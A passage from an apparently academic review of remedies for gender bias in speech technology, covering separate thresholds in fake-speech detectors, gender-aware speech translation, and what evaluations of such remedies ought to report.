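Separate thresholds help less when the training data are unbalanced. In the later experiment on training composition, Fursule and colleagues trained detectors on all the men's recordings and a quarter of the women's. With one threshold, the average false-alarm rates were 4.2% for women and 0.9% for men. With separate thresholds, they were 3.4% and 1.2%. For detectors trained on all the recordings from both genders, separate thresholds brought both rates to 2.2%. Separate thresholds can correct for scores that are too high or too low, but they can't help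 a detector that hasn't learned to distinguish women's genuine speech from fakes.

A system with separate thresholds for men and women needs the speaker's gender for every decision, while remedies that change the training need gender labels only for the training data. A bank could ask customers their gender when they register their voices, and let them decline to answer. A system that checks unknown callers for fake speech would have to infer gender from the voice, and might apply the men's threshold to a woman with a low voice. Non-binary speakers have no threshold of their own. An attacker who knew which gender had the more lenient threshold could choose a fake voice of that gender.

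Translation is different because the correct output can depend on the speaker's gender. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a model that infers the speaker's gender from their voice or uses the gender they have stated. Its developers first used GPT-4 to rewrite some of the training translations, because the software that produced them was biased.

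### What a test of a remedy should report

A remedy can shrink the gap by making everyone's results worse, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that it works. Pang and colleagues' model with λ fixed at 10 had one of the smallest gaps but was worse at recognising emotions than the original. A good test includes the error for women and for men, before and after the remedy, and a comparison with the same model after ordinary training. For detectors, it also includes separate figures for false alarms and misses. Fursule and colleagues also recommend publishing the gender composition of the training data with the results.

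The uncertainty in a remedy's estimated benefit should reflect how much the benefit varies between speakers. Suppose a remedy lowers the WER of 20 women by 0.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between them. The standard error is 2/√20, or about 0.45 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 0.1. Researchers should also train each version of the model several times.

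Finally, researchers should test a remedy on speakers and conditions they didn't use to choose it or its settings. Fucci and colleagues chose their probabilities on separate validation talks, and got different effects on men in their two test sets. In the experiment on training composition, Fursule and colleagues set thresholds using one kind of fake speech and applied them to others, and the detectors flagged more than 70% of genuine recordings as fake.
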